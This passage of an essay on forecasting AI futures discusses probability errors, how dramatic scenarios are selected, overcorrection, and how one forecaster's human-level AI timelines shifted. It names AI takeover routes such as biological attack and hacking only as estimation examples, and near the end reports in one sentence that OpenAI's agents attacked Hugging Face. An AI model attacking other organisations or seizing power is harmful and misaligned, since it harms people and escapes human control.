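The separate answers add up to an impossible 126%. Similarly, a reader who estimates the chances of an AI takeover by biological attack, by hacking and by political influence will probably reach a higher total than one who estimates only the overall chance of a takeover. Expertise may not prevent this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Afterwards, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to well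 over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who had generally forecast better, were affected most.

Leaving possibilities out causes the opposite error. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some major causes, people assigned far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems", and even experienced mechanics made this mistake. Someone who takes their list of AI futures from a skewed set will probably also give too little weight to futures that aren't on it. A reader can reduce both errors by describing ordinary futures in as much detail as catastrophes, then adjusting the probabilities until they add up to 100%.

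The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from tournaments on world politics that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts about 10% more accurate. The training combined several habits, such as looking for comparable past cases, so it is unclear which of them helped. Most of the questions also had answers within a year, while AI scenarios often cover much longer periods.

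### Correcting too much

A reader who knows about selection can also discount dramatic futures too heavily. If the real selection ratio is 5 but the reader assumes 20, the backward calculation gives 31% instead of the correct 64%. The correction applies only to estimates based on counting stories. Someone who reached an estimate by examining the arguments shouldn't lower it because dramatic stories are overrepresented.

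*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* recommends being only "a little more skeptical" of a prediction that would make a good plot. Its example, the film *Contagion*, shows the danger of being too skeptical. The film's virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, often within 48 hours. Covid-19 killed a far smaller share and usually took at least two weeks to do so. But a viewer in 2011 who dismissed the idea of a global pandemic as a film plot would have made a worse mistake than one who believed the film's death rate. The film-makers, whose adviser had helped to eradicate smallpox, had exaggerated the details of an event that was coming.

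Lifland may have overcorrected for selection in 2021. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for human-level AI was then 2060, and he generally assumed that people in AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates. By July 2022, AI had improved on tests of mathematics and general knowledge much faster than he had expected, and his median had moved to about 2050. By April 2025, it was 2031. This doesn't prove that 2060 was wrong, and selection may have affected his later forecasts too, since he attributes a three-year shift in 2024 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AI sooner. But he couldn't judge whether a group's arguments were right just from knowing that it might be biased, while the test results gave him evidence about AI itself.

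Fergnani recommends balancing each extreme vision of the future with an equally extreme opposite. This would give readers a wider range of scenarios, but they might then assume that utopia and disaster are equally likely, which is no better founded than assuming that disaster is certain. He also thinks language models are unlikely to show certain kinds of human behaviour unless people program them to, which looks too confident after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His request that authors spell out the chain of events is more useful, because readers can then reject one step without dismissing the whole story.
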